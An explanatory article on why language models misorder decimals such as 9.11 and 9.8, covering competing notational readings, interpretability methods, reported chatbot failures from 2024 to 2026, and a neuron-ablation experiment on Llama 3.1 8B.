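# Language Model Errors from Competing Readings of the Same Symbols

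## What it means for a model to misread a symbol

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. As decimals, 9.8 is larger, because it equals 9.80. Some of the models that made this mistake could already solve hard mathematics problems, and *Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how models handle numbers, compares them to a careless student who knows the method but still gets the answer wrong.

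One explanation starts from the fact that 9.11 can be a decimal, a software release, a date or a Bible verse. In all but the first, 9.11 comes after 9.8. A reading here is what a model takes a string of characters to stand for, and the question of how 9.11 compares with 9.8 has at least six readings.

| Reading | 9.8 | 9.11 | Larger or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 9 and 80 hundredths | 9 and 11 hundredths | 9.8 |
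| Software version | version 9, release 8 | version 9, release 11 | 9.11 |
| Month and day | September 8 | September 11 | 9.11 |
| Day and month | 9 August | 9 November | 9.11 |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 8 | chapter 9, verse 11 | 9.11 |
| Whole-number reading | 9, then 8 | 9, then 11 | 9.11 |

The whole-number reading treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so .11 counts as more than .8 because 11 is more than 8. This is a faulty rule for reading decimals, not a convention that writers use, but it happens to give the same order as version numbers.

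9.8 is larger only when the numbers are read as decimals, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which misreading caused it, or whether a misreading caused it at all. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gave models one worked example and then asked them to compare numbers written in different notations. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always picked whichever number came second. A model with that habit would also answer 9.11 here because it comes second, not because it read the numbers as dates or verses.

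Other pairs of numbers distinguish the readings better. A model that puts 9.13 above 9.8 is probably not reading them as day and month, because there is no thirteenth month. If it puts 9.75 above 9.8, the most likely explanations are the version-number and whole-number readings, because there is no September 75 and no ninth chapter in the Bible reaches verse 75. Only the day-and-month reading puts 8.11 above 9.8, since 8 November falls after 9 August; the other five put 9.8 higher. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model could extend a date-like pattern to dates that do not exist.

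*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, writes out its reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8. The model notes that both numbers start with 9, observes that 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that .11 is greater than .8. This is the whole-number reading, which treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that written reasoning does not entirely match the process that produces a model's decision. The model could have reached its answer in some other way and then written a justification for it, so researchers look inside the network.

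### From characters to an answer

A language model works on tokens rather than characters. Software first splits the text into these tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digit groups or punctuation marks. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", and the paper treats this split as a cause of the error in its own right. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999 (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024), so it receives "11" as one unit rather than two digits.

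The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between token positions, for instance from the word "bigger" to the place where the answer will begin. Its feed-forward part, the MLP, then processes each position separately with a large set of neurons. A neuron is a single unit whose activation, a number, researchers can measure or change. Both parts add their results to the vector they received:

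new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the model answers with the number alone. Both possible answers begin with "9" and ".", so the choice between them falls at the next token, "8" or "11". Let D be the score of "8" minus the score of "11". The probability of "8" is then e^D times that of "11", and at D = −2 the model is about seven times as likely to write the wrong answer as the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every component adds to a running sum, so researchers can split a score approximately into contributions from single components. Competition between readings can therefore be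 fairly literal, with some components raising D, others lowering it, and the total deciding the answer. The contributions are not fully separate, however, because later layers respond to the output of earlier ones.

The downward push could come from other notations in the training data, which includes release notes, sermons, news reports, price lists and mathematics textbooks. The tokens "9", "." and "11" can appear in any of these, and the tokens alone don't show which notation is in use. A model has to use the surrounding words to tell a decimal from a version number, and a bare question supplies few of them. English punctuation distinguishes some notations, since Bible references usually take a colon and American dates a slash. But version numbers nearly always take a point, as do German dates. A version number therefore seems a likelier competing reading of 9.11 than a Bible verse.

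Individual neurons do not separate these uses cleanly either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurons of language models as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also appear when a model has enough neurons for every concept. Whatever the cause, a neuron that fires on Bible verses may also respond to unrelated things, and the same is true of attention heads.

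### The hypothesis and what it predicts

Under the competing-readings hypothesis, the model knows enough to answer correctly but errs because a wrong reading of the symbols outweighs the right one. The alternative is that the model never learned a working rule for decimals. A model that lacks the rule needs training, whereas one that has it may need only a clearer question.

1. Errors occur only where the readings disagree. For two numbers with the same whole part and no zero straight after the point, the decimal and whole-number readings conflict exactly when one number has more digits after the point and those digits start lower. So 9.11 against 9.8 is risky, while 9.85 against 9.8 and 9.3 against 9.8 are safe.
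2. Cues that fix the reading remove the error. Asking about 9.8 and 9.11 metres should help. Asking which software release is newer should bring back 9.11, this time as the correct answer.
3. Suppressing signals of the wrong reading helps more than suppressing random ones. Switching off neurons tied to Bible verses, for example, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 on such comparisons.
4. The right answer can be recovered from the model's internals, even on occasions when the model gives the wrong one.

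Errors confined to conflicting pairs would be weak evidence of misreading on their own, because a model whose only rule for decimals was the whole-number rule would fail on the same pairs for lack of knowledge. Models also make some errors on pairs that don't conflict. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports that Llama 3 8B made errors when comparing whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, where no other notation reverses the order. It got 6% wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. The hypothesis therefore requires an error rate on conflicting pairs far above this background.

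Cues are stronger evidence of a misreading, because the word "decimal" can't help a model that has no rule for decimals. But the cue must only indicate the reading. A prompt that also explains how to pad 9.8 to 9.80 supplies the method, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model already knew it. Some changes of wording also help without being cues. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), which treats the failure as dependent on format, tests Llama 3.1 8B on the same question with and without an opening "Q:". That prefix doesn't name a notation, so if it changes the answer, researchers still need to find how it is linked to any particular reading.

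### Tools for looking inside

Ablation means setting chosen neurons or components to zero and seeing how the output changes. Here, researchers would measure D before and after. Ablation normally makes a model worse at something, and researchers infer that the missing part was needed. But if competing readings cause the error, removing the right neurons should improve the answer.

An improvement after ablation is hard to interpret without controls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with the effect of ablating an equal number of random components, and checking what else the intervention disturbs. Sharkey and colleagues note that zeroing neurons can also push a network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave oddly. With those controls, ablation can show that a group of neurons contributes to the error on the prompts tested, but not that "Bible verse" is the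 right description of the contribution, because the neurons are probably polysemantic. If ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the neurons don't contribute, since other parts of the network may carry the same signal and sustain the behaviour.

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. If copying a component's activation from the Italian run into the French run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some information about which country the prompt names. For decimals, a researcher could pair a prompt that the model gets right with one that it gets wrong. In an invented example, D is +3 in the good run and −2 in the bad one, and copying the output of a few attention heads from the good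 run raises D in the bad run to +1. The patch has recovered three of the five points of difference, or 60%, and this fraction is a standard measure. Patching cannot detect what the two runs share. In the capitals example, it cannot find the part of the network that encodes that the answer is a city, and if both decimal prompts ask for a comparison, it may miss the components that compare the numbers.

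Single neurons are awkward targets for either method, so researchers often look for features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a model's activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of nearly all zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises poor rebuilding and large or numerous nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, called a feature, which tends to match one concept.

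Feature labels deserve caution. They often come from reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B under "references to biblical texts and verses", a label written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Such a label summarises what activates the feature, not what the feature does to the output. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* gives features names like "length confusion" and "error blocker", which are claims about what the features do that only an intervention can test. The features themselves can also change between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

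Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good example of an intervention on features. The model normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated its California features. An equivalent intervention on a model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.8 would suppress a version-number feature, strengthen a decimal feature and change the answer to 9.8.

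A probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's internal activations, is the natural tool for checking whether a model that gives the wrong answer still contains the right one. Its results are easy to over-interpret. If a probe can tell from the activations that 9.8 is the larger decimal while the model writes 9.11, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between containing information and using it, and adds that a model's internal vectors hold a good deal of information that never shows in its next-token predictions.

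In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang trained an image model to count shapes, then measured where the count was present and where the model used it. In the final layers, probes read the count at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but patching them could change the answer. The experiment used one small vision model and artificial images, so it doesn't show how often language models behave this way. It does show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on information that a probe can read.

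Another problem with probing for comparisons is that the probe may do the comparing. If a model stores the sizes of 9.8 and 9.11 separately, even a very simple probe can learn to subtract one from the other and report the larger, although the model never performs that step. A common check is to retrain the probe on random labels, which shows how much of its accuracy comes from its capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. This check does not detect a probe that computes the comparison from sizes the model stores.

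Researchers can better test whether a model uses the information a probe found by removing the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction, then running the rest of the model. If the answers change, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If the answers stay the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also warns that a sparse autoencoder feature can be easy to interpret and still have no effect on what the model does.

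## Decimal comparison and subtraction errors, 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 reports

The mistake became widely known in July 2024, partly through a Chinese television singing contest. In an online vote on *Singer 2024*, Sun Nan received 13.8% and Chanté Moore 13.11%, and some viewers claimed that 13.11% was the larger share. One commenter suggested asking an AI, and chatbots also gave conflicting answers. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi and Baichuan's Baixiaoying answered incorrectly at first, then corrected themselves when the user took them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen ran Python code to find the answer. ByteDance's Doubao answered correctly at once and compared the numbers to US$9.90 and US$9.11.

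Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, and Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, made the test famous on X. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all answered 9.11. Goodside said that well-known weaknesses such as bad arithmetic had become so rare that the remaining errors now shocked users.

Most of these reports are based on one try per chatbot, and their results don't always agree. For example, TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists Doubao among the models that failed. Chatbots usually generate their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one chat and wrong in another.

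According to the blogger Java Tech Enthusiast, in *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, putting the numbers before or after the question also often changed the answer. Neither order makes clear whether 9.11 is a decimal. The post gives no counts, and its account of which order helps conflicts with the failure of Goodside's prompt, which put the numbers first: "9.11 and 9.9 – which is bigger?" The post therefore supports only the general point that order had an effect.

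### GPT-5 and subtraction

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The next day VentureBeat reported that the model had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, and users reported that it answered −0.21. The correct answer is 5.90 − 5.11 = 0.79.

Similar reports followed. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes GPT-5 in Microsoft 365 solving 10.9 = x + 10.11 as x = −0.21. In *GPT-5 fails a very simple math question*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that GPT-5 gave −0.2 for 5.10 + x = 5.9. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, a 2026 poll that collected 48 answers from language models, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku said that 9.11 was greater than 9.9 by 0.21, which is equivalent to saying that 9.9 − 9.11 is −0.21.

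| Subtraction | Correct answer | Reported answer | Digits after the point, subtracted as whole numbers | Right size, wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 − 5.11 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 9 − 11 = −2 | −0.79 |
| 10.9 − 10.11 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 9 − 11 = −2 | −0.79 |
| 5.9 − 5.10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −0.8 |
| 9.9 − 9.11 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 9 − 11 = −2 | −0.79 |

Each reported answer is 1 less than the correct one. A pure version-number reading can't produce this pattern, because it would count releases and give 9 − 11 = −2. The whole-number reading leads to the same subtraction. Even if a model then wrote −2 as −0.2 or −0.02, it would not get −0.21. The models also didn't just put a minus sign on the correct answer, since that would give −0.79 and −0.8.

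One procedure does reproduce all four answers. Suppose a model wrongly takes 5.11 to be larger than 5.9. The answer to 5.9 − 5.11 must then be negative, and its size is 5.11 − 5.90:

1. In the hundredths column, 1 − 0 = 1.
2. In the tenths column, 1 − 9 needs a borrow from the ones, so 11 − 9 = 2.
3. In the ones column, 5 − 5 = 0 if the model forgets the borrow.
4. With the minus sign, the result is −0.21.

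If the correct answer is d, the procedure gives −(1 − d), which equals d − 1. For 5.9 − 5.10, the correct answer is 0.80 and the procedure gives −0.20, which matches the reported answer.

The answers look like a mixture of two readings. The minus sign follows from judging the wrong number larger, but the digits come from decimal subtraction, with .9 correctly treated as .90. This is an inference from four wrong answers, and the models may not subtract column by column. But an ordinary borrowing slip seems less likely, because 5.90 − 5.10 needs no borrowing when done in the right order.

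If this is right, it favours the competing-readings hypothesis over a simple lack of knowledge, because a model that could only read .9 as 9 and .11 as 11 would have no obvious way to reach 0.21.

Writing order may also matter, because the minus sign comes before the digits and a model that answers immediately must commit to a sign before it has written any working. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of early commitment in a different calculation, whose answer is −25. Google's Gemma 4, without a separate reasoning phase, began with "-1", then worked through the steps and corrected its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma, which revises many tokens together, also favoured −1 at first but changed it to −25 before finishing. The sign was right from the start in both cases, so the example supports only the point about early commitment.

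Few people repeated the GPT-5 test often enough to estimate an error rate. In the August 2025 forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, one person ran 5.9 = x + 5.11 fifty times on each of four models. The model gpt-5-chat-latest, which answers without reasoning first, was correct 4 times. GPT-5 with reasoning set to minimal was correct 47 times, and its smaller versions, mini and nano, were each correct all 50 times.

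Those gaps are far too large to be chance. The smallest version made no errors, so small model size alone doesn't explain the failure. But the test can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because gpt-5-chat-latest may also differ from the others in its training. VentureBeat noted that ChatGPT chose automatically between thinking and non-thinking modes and seemed to pick non-thinking for many users. That could explain why only some people saw the error.

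United Nations University also reports a small experiment on the effect of earlier answers. In one conversation, GPT-5 first gave the correct answer, 0.79. The experimenter switched to GPT-4o, which answered −0.21 and presented this as a correction. When the experimenter switched back, GPT-5 also answered −0.21. This was only one session, but GPT-5 had already shown it could do the subtraction, so the wrong answer in the conversation probably influenced its second attempt.

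### What changes the answer

Patrick Stevens proposed the competing-readings explanation directly in *LLM arithmetic*, a short blog post from December 2025. On Stevens's account, a model associates 3.9 − 3.11 with dates and Bible verses, so it treats the 9 more like 09 than like 90. If so, a signal that the question is mathematics should fix the answer. Stevens wrote the subtraction in TeX, a typesetting language used by mathematicians, by putting a dollar sign at each end. Every model Stevens tried then got it right, including small ones that had failed on the plain version.

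The post doesn't name the models or give the number of runs for each, so it's closer to an anecdote than an experiment. TeX could also help by prompting a model to write out more steps, or because dollar signs suggest prices, which are decimals too. Stevens's account of the misreading also doesn't fit the reported digits well. If the model treated the 9 as 09, it would compute 3.09 − 3.11 and get −0.02, but the reported answers to such subtractions were of the form −0.21.

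The idea that mathematical context is enough has a bigger problem. The equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 is plainly mathematics, yet gpt-5-chat-latest got it wrong 46 times out of 50. If a competing reading, such as Bible verse numbering, is responsible, it must be able to outweigh quite strong evidence for the decimal one.

Adding a zero to 5.9 removes the conflict between readings. A user in the gpt-5-chat-latest thread reported that the model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. Another user told the model to write all numbers to the same number of decimal places, and it changed 5.9 to 5.90 and reached 0.79. Neither user said how many times they ran the test. The result shows the model can subtract numbers with two decimal places, but it doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because even a model that knew only the whole-number rule would compare 90 with 11 and put 5.90 and 5.11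 in the right order.

Stating the context is a cleaner test because it doesn't give the model a method. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". However, those users added the phrase after a wrong answer, and a follow-up question hints that the answer was wrong. With only two options, a model that switches its answer whenever it is questioned would seem to have benefited from the context. A fairer comparison would ask the question in the first message of a new conversation, with and without the phrase, and repeat each version many times.

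Forum users who specified in their questions that they meant numbers got conflicting results. In the forum thread *ChatGPT*, Gasman first got the wrong answer, then got the right one after asking about "the number 9.11". But in *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, another user asked ChatGPT to compare "the numbers 9.11 and 9.9", and it replied that 9.11 was greater "mathematically". These are single tries, possibly on different models, but the second shows that a model can call its answer mathematical and still get the order wrong.

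By mid-2025, some models were making the opposite mistake, reading version numbers as decimals. In *9.9 vs 9.11*, Zhu Liang (2025), who writes for the maker of a model-testing tool, reports that several models all answered correctly when asked only which is bigger. When asked which version is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9, which is wrong for software. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but explained its choice as if the versions were decimals.

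Liang suggests that developers had largely fixed errors on the well-known question by making models assume a mathematical reading. The test is small and doesn't cover how the models were trained, so this is only a guess. Still, a model could answer the bare question correctly because its default reading changed, without getting any better at telling the two notations apart.

The effect of line breaks is harder to explain by competing readings of the symbols. The user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest fifty times also found it was correct about 45% of the time with the prompt on one line and about 10% with the same text on three lines. The user did not say how many runs these two figures came from, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Prompt layout also had an effect in controlled tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

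*Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes the error to tokenisation, arguing that the model compares the final tokens of the two numbers, "11" and "9", and so ranks 9.11 above 9.9. This is close to the whole-number reading applied to tokens. But line breaks elsewhere in a prompt should not change the tokens for 5.9 and 5.11. If accuracy changes anyway, the way the numbers are split into tokens can't be sufficient to cause the error, though it may still make the wrong comparison easier.

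### The reasons that models write

When a model explains its wrong answer, the explanation sometimes contains the whole-number rule. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reasoned step by step but answered incorrectly because it applied the rule in one step, stating that "11 is greater than 8". *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* contrasts this with a version of the same model trained to use tools, which compared the numbers with a line of Python and answered correctly.

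The seven wrong answers in Opper's poll are more varied. GPT-3.5 Turbo said outright that 11 is greater than 9, and GPT-4.1 Nano made the similar claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B correctly noted that 9.11 has a 1 in the hundredths place and 9.9 has a 0, but this doesn't decide the comparison. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, but then said that both had a 1 in the tenths place. One answer from Mistral Small argued that 9.9 was larger before choosing 9.11. Llama 3.1 8B gave no real reason, and Claude 3 Haiku gave the difference as 0.21.

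According to Opper's summary, the wrong votes came from treating the decimals as whole numbers. That fits the explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo and probably the one from GPT-4.1 Nano, but the others don't show this error. The GLM answer looks more like a misread digit.

None of the seven mentions a date, a verse or a software version. This could mean that those readings played no part, but ordering releases, verses or days in September also means comparing 9 with 11, so the sentence "11 is greater than 9" fits several readings equally well.

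The other reason is that a model asked about numbers tends to explain its answer as people do, in terms of tenths, hundredths and digits after the point. People rarely justify a decimal comparison by saying that 11 September comes after 9 September, so a model is unlikely to write that, even if date-related neurons pushed it towards 9.11.

Correct answers mention the other readings more often. In the same poll, Kimi K2.5 warned against treating the decimals as integers or version numbers. Llama 4 Scout wrote that 9.11 seems larger at first glance because 11 is greater than 9, then changed 9.9 to 9.90 and chose correctly. These explanations may reflect a real conflict inside the model, or they may equally come from the many articles about this mistake, which newer models could have seen in training.

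### Results from 2026

Opper's poll gives the broadest picture of how models now answer the comparison. In it, 41 of 48 answers (85%) were correct. The page is undated, but the polling tool launched in March 2026, according to its announcement, *Show HN*, and the poll probably ran no later than June, judging by the models included. Most of the models that failed were old or small. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered correctly, as did some small models, including Ministral 3B.

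Felix Wunderlich, the tool's creator, explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that every model answers independently, with no system prompt, and gives a vote and its reasoning. These conditions are more equal than those in the 2024 screenshots. But each entry answered only once, so the poll can't distinguish a model that always fails from one that fails occasionally. The two entries labelled Mistral Small voted for different options. The question also included the word "number". Option A was always 9.11, so a model that tends to choose the first option would have appeared to misread the decimals.

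In three smaller polls by Opper, newer models all answered correctly. *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, from mid-2026, covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Fable 5 added that people who think 9.11 is bigger are treating the numbers as version numbers or whole numbers. In *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, which covered four models, Grok 4.3 justified its correct answer by comparing "the hundredths digit 9" with 1, although both are tenths digits. The third poll, *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, asked four models in Japanese whether 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

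Together, the polls contain 12 correct answers out of 12. Even if these were independent draws from one group of models, a true error rate as high as 22% would still be compatible with them at the usual 95% level. The polls also don't report how much reasoning each model did before it voted, so they don't show how well the newest models compare decimals when they have to answer immediately.

The best recent evidence on that point comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a wider test of 18 models on 544 elementary questions, run in November 2026. It has no separate result for 9.11 and 9.9. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. Under the strictest score, a group counts only if a model answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 answers in total.

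On the groups covering mathematics and rule-following, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on this measure at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its lowest. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 69.6% to 2.2% when it did no reasoning. Even very strong models can become unreliable on easy symbolic tasks when they reason less. These percentages overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

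It's also unclear how far this applies to decimals. In the category closest to the 9.11 question, which covers magnitude, comparison and units, extra reasoning raised the strict score by an average of only 4.9 percentage points, compared with 19.6 points for basic arithmetic. These averages come from only five and three groups, respectively. A direct test would be to have the same model compare 9.9 with 9.11 and calculate 5.9 − 5.11 many times, with reasoning on and off.

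## Switching off Bible-verse and date neurons in Llama 3.1

Transcripts and polls show when models make the mistake, but not which parts of the network produce it. In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's small chat model, and lets a user switch them off. *Monitor* (2024), by Meng, Huang and colleagues, describes the tool and includes the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 as one of its examples. When they switched off 500 neurons associated with Bible verses, the model's accuracy on such comparisons rose from 55% to 76%.

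### How Monitor labels and ranks neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each, or 458,752 in total. That is far too many for people to label by hand, so Transluce used language models. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain the procedure:

1. They ran a large collection of web pages and chatbot conversations through Llama and kept the passages on which each neuron was most active. Activations can be negative, so they did the same for each neuron's most negative values.
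2. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens highlighted, and wrote a short description. It did this 25 times.
3. Another model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new passages. Twenty of these activated the neuron strongly and five were random.
4. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

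The descriptions cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. On 100 random neurons they had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk about this work, Steinhardt called the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality". But human quality isn't very high here, since even a correlation of 0.61 leaves over 60% of the variation in activation unexplained, on passages chosen mostly because the neuron responds strongly to them. With a simulator that had no special training, the averages fell to 0.38 for these descriptions and 0.34 for the human expert's.

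For a given prompt, Monitor can rank neurons by activation, which measures how strongly each one fires, or by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributes to a chosen output:

attribution = a × ∂s/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, s is the score of the output, and ∂s/∂a is the rate at which s changes with a. The product estimates how much the score would drop if the activation went to zero.

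As an invented example, suppose s is D, the score of "8" minus the score of "11". If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each extra unit of activation lowers D by 0.4, its attribution is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The neuron pushes the model towards 9.11, so switching it off should raise D by about 0.8. This is only an estimate, because the rate may change as the activation falls from 2 to 0. The estimate is even rougher for hundreds of neurons at once, since neurons in later layers respond to those in earlier ones. A very active neuron can also have an attribution near zero if the answer hardly depends on it.

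Monitor then groups the top neurons into clusters. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which used Transluce's tools to study moral dilemmas, describes the steps. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description, and an embedding model turns it into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. A standard algorithm merges nearby vectors into clusters until the average distance between them is too large. GPT-4o-mini then writes a title for each cluster. The clusters therefore group neurons with similar descriptions, whether or not those neurons have similar effects on the answer.

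To switch neurons off, the user gives Monitor a phrase such as "Bible verses". In the decimal test, the researchers zeroed the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched the phrase, about 0.1% of the total. Since the match depends on the descriptions, some of the 500 may have been nearly inactive on these questions, so zeroing them would have changed little.

### What surfaced for 9.8 and 9.11

Llama answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8, and Monitor showed clusters about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and objects falling near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 m/s² due to gravity.

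9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or Bible verses, so either reading could explain the error. Gravity can't explain it in the same way, because 9.8 m/s² is an ordinary decimal. The gravity neurons may have fired only because 9.8 often appears in texts about physics.

The same could be true of the September 11 neurons. Dasdan and colleagues found that words from the setting of a moral dilemma often appeared in the titles of prominent clusters, and they warn that a high rank doesn't by itself show that a neuron influences the answer. The number 9.11 would probably activate some neurons related to September 11 even if they didn't influence the answer.

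The attacks also can't explain the error in general. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Llama 3.1 8B compared 10.9 and 10.11 incorrectly in one prompt layout, and 10 November is not a famous date. Meng and colleagues needed a larger set of numbers to find out whether any of these clusters mattered beyond a single question.

### The test on 1,280 questions

Each question compared two numbers of the form X.Y and X.Z, such as 9.8 and 9.11. X ranged from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. Each pair appeared in both orders in each of two question templates, which gives 20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions.

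| Neurons switched off | Accuracy | Approximate number correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 704 |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 691–730 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 973 |
| Bible verses, dates and phone versions | 77% or 79% | 986 or 1,011 |

The last row has two figures because the text and the table in *Monitor* disagree.

Switching off the Bible-verse neurons cut the error rate from 45% to 24%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any small disturbance to the network would have helped.

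Also switching off the date and phone-version neurons gained only another 1 to 3 points. The random runs differed from each other by as much as 3 points, so this extra gain could easily be noise. Dates and versions may still matter. If the same neurons respond to verses, dates and versions, switching off the verse neurons would already have removed most of the effect. Switching off the date neurons alone, and then the version neurons alone, would be more informative.

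Accuracy was 100% when Z had only one digit. The competing-readings hypothesis predicts this, because all the readings then agree. The result suggests that Llama understood the question, but a model that used only the whole-number rule would get the same score.

Llama's初始 score of 55% could have two explanations. It might have misread the numbers in nearly half the questions, or neither reading might have been strong enough to decide the answer, so that it often chose whichever number came first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first number would score 50%. Separate results for the two orders would help distinguish these explanations.

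The design is also a problem because the correct answer is always the number with fewer digits. Anything that made Llama prefer shorter numbers would have raised its score, even if it understood decimals no better. One check would be to add pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger. Llama should still get these right if switching off the verse neurons makes it read decimals properly, but it should start getting them wrong if the change only makes it prefer shorter numbers.

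### Why switching off the neurons might help

Meng and colleagues raise several doubts about their own explanation. One is that the intervention may simply have reduced noise. Neurons unrelated to the comparison still add to the model's running sum, and removing enough of them could let a weak but correct signal through. On this account, the verse neurons do harm because they are active and irrelevant, not because they are connected with verses.

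The random neurons are not a very good control, because most of them probably respond little to numbers, while neurons that respond to chapter and verse are likely to be active on 9.11. A fairer comparison would be to switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on the questions but whose descriptions are unrelated to Bible verses or dates.

Meng and colleagues found that neurons related to climbing also fired on the comparison but did not matter to the answer. This counts against the simplest version of the noise explanation, in which removing any active but irrelevant neurons would help. It also shows how easy it is to misread a list of active neurons. Climbing would have been a very plausible source of the error, because American rock climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10, 5.11 and so on, with 5.11 harder than 5.9.

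Another reason for doubt is that the neurons are polysemantic. Choi and colleagues report that in experiments with Monitor, some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also note that neurons with high attribution are sometimes active at lower levels, where their descriptions may not apply. For example, a neuron could respond most strongly to "John 3:16" and more weakly to any two whole numbers separated by a punctuation mark.

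If so, "Bible verse" describes what the neuron does in other texts, while its effect on 9.11 is closer to making the model read 9 and 11 as whole numbers. The experiment would still support the idea that a wrong reading outweighs the right one, but it wouldn't show that the wrong reading has anything to do with the Bible. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether the same neurons are equally active on other pairs of whole numbers, such as football scores, and whether switching them off impairs the model's knowledge of Bible verses.

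The descriptions are also least accurate in the layers that may matter most. Their average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, then rises again. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* corrected the same mistake by patching attention in layer 10 and searched for the neurons responsible in layers 7 to 15.

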